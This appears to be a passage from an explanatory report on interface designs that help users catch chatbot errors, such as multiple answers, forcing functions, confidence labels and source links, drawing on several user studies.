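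| | Both right | Answers conflict | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the answer (80) | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsure (12) | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Has learned something false (8) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 83 | 6 | 11 |

A user who saw only one answer to each question would get 14 wrong answers. A user who saw two could look up the six questions where the answers conflicted, which would leave 11 errors. More answers would reveal more of the chatbot's uncertainty, but the eight learned errors would remain, and the user might be more confident in them after seeing several answers agree. A second chatbot would help the user catch those errors only where it had learned something different.

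Users don't necessarily take disagreement between an AI's answers as a warning. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found that showing several responses had no statistically significant effect on how people saw the system. Some participants checked the responses against one another, but one thought a system whose answers disagreed must be more knowledgeable.

People rely less on answers that contradict themselves. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports an experiment with videos about language models, in which participants agreed with 85% of consistent answers and 62% of self-contradictory ones. Those who had watched the video describing language models as machines agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers.

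### Prompts to think first

Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, by delaying it, asking for a first guess or requiring them to answer questions about it. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions.

Extra time alone doesn't seem to be enough for users to catch errors. Participants in the labelling experiment had to look at each screenshot for at least 30 seconds, and still rated right and wrong answers almost the same. In the study of clarifying questions, people had to wait 20 seconds before evaluating a response, and most took longer, yet they accepted many faulty ones. Neither study had a group that could answer immediately, so the waiting may have helped a little. But the short delay that Sun and colleagues tested didn't make people significantly more sceptical.

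Asking people to form their own view first has produced mixed results. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, discusses a study that tried to reduce the effect of made-up information by having users read, highlight or formulate something themselves first. It cites the study as evidence that such steps, known as forcing functions, can sometimes make people more likely to defer to a machine. The paper also warns of "alert fatigue" among physicians, who can start to ignore warnings when they see too many.

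Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forced reflection during longer work. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. A second had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

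None of the prompts significantly reduced missed errors or rejections of sound drafts compared with no prompt. According to the abstract, the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", and people who used it missed the fewest errors and rejected the fewest sound drafts. But for missed errors, the only significant difference was between the assumptions prompt and the what-if prompt, which had the worst result.

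A second analysis, which accounted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt. However, the order of all four groups is the exact reverse of that in the first analysis, and the difference between tasks with and without errors is also reversed, so accurate and inaccurate feedback may have been coded the wrong way round. If so, the assumptions prompt roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback, but as published the two analyses don't settle whether the prompt helps.

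The prompts didn't measurably increase the effort people reported across the tasks as a whole. The result might differ for someone who has to answer such questions several times a day, after the novelty has worn off.

### Whether users dislike the designs that help

A company has little reason to adopt a design that helps users catch errors if it drives them away, and several of these results suggest that what users prefer can conflict with what helps them catch errors. Clarifying questions made people more satisfied, but people also accepted more mistakes. Conflicting answers improved comprehension but made the AI look less capable. In the writing experiment, people rated the what-if prompt as more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but those who used it missed more errors. Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which the prompts that reduced overreliance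 most were often the ones that people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

But people do like some of the designs that help. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and users want them. The interviewees in the labelling study saw sources as proof they could inspect, and preferred to see the relevant excerpt next to the claim because it saved them work. Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which highlighting parts of an answer according to their factual accuracy made it easier to check and increased trust. Unlike forced reflection, which adds to the effort of checking, these designs reduce it.

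Users also say they want to know when a chatbot is unsure. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users for the same study, 79% said this was important for health advice, compared with 42% for games, role-play and entertainment. People may not choose what they say they want in a survey, since participants in *Fool Me, Fool Me* preferred unmarked falsehoods to marked ones. But that preference disappeared once mistakes made them lose time, so people may accept more friction when they expect to bear the consequences of an error themselves.

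The apparent conflict also depends on when a company asks users for their opinion. Zheng and colleagues measured satisfaction before they told participants about the planted mistakes, so the higher rating came partly from people who didn't yet know they had chosen a lock that would arrive too late. In the labelling experiment, participants rated their overall impression of the chatbot both before and after learning whether it was right. The rating fell by an average of 0.81 points out of 5 among those who saw a high-confidence indicator and by 0.63 among those who saw a low-confidence one. Part of this difference may arise because high-confidence answers made a better first impression, but the result suggests that admitting doubt can reduce how much users' opinion of a chatbot falls when an answer turns out to be wrong.

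A company that surveyed users again after a few weeks might therefore see more value in honest labels than one that measured only first reactions. But users who never discovered an error would still have no reason to lower their rating, and might remember the extra check or the low-confidence label only as an inconvenience.
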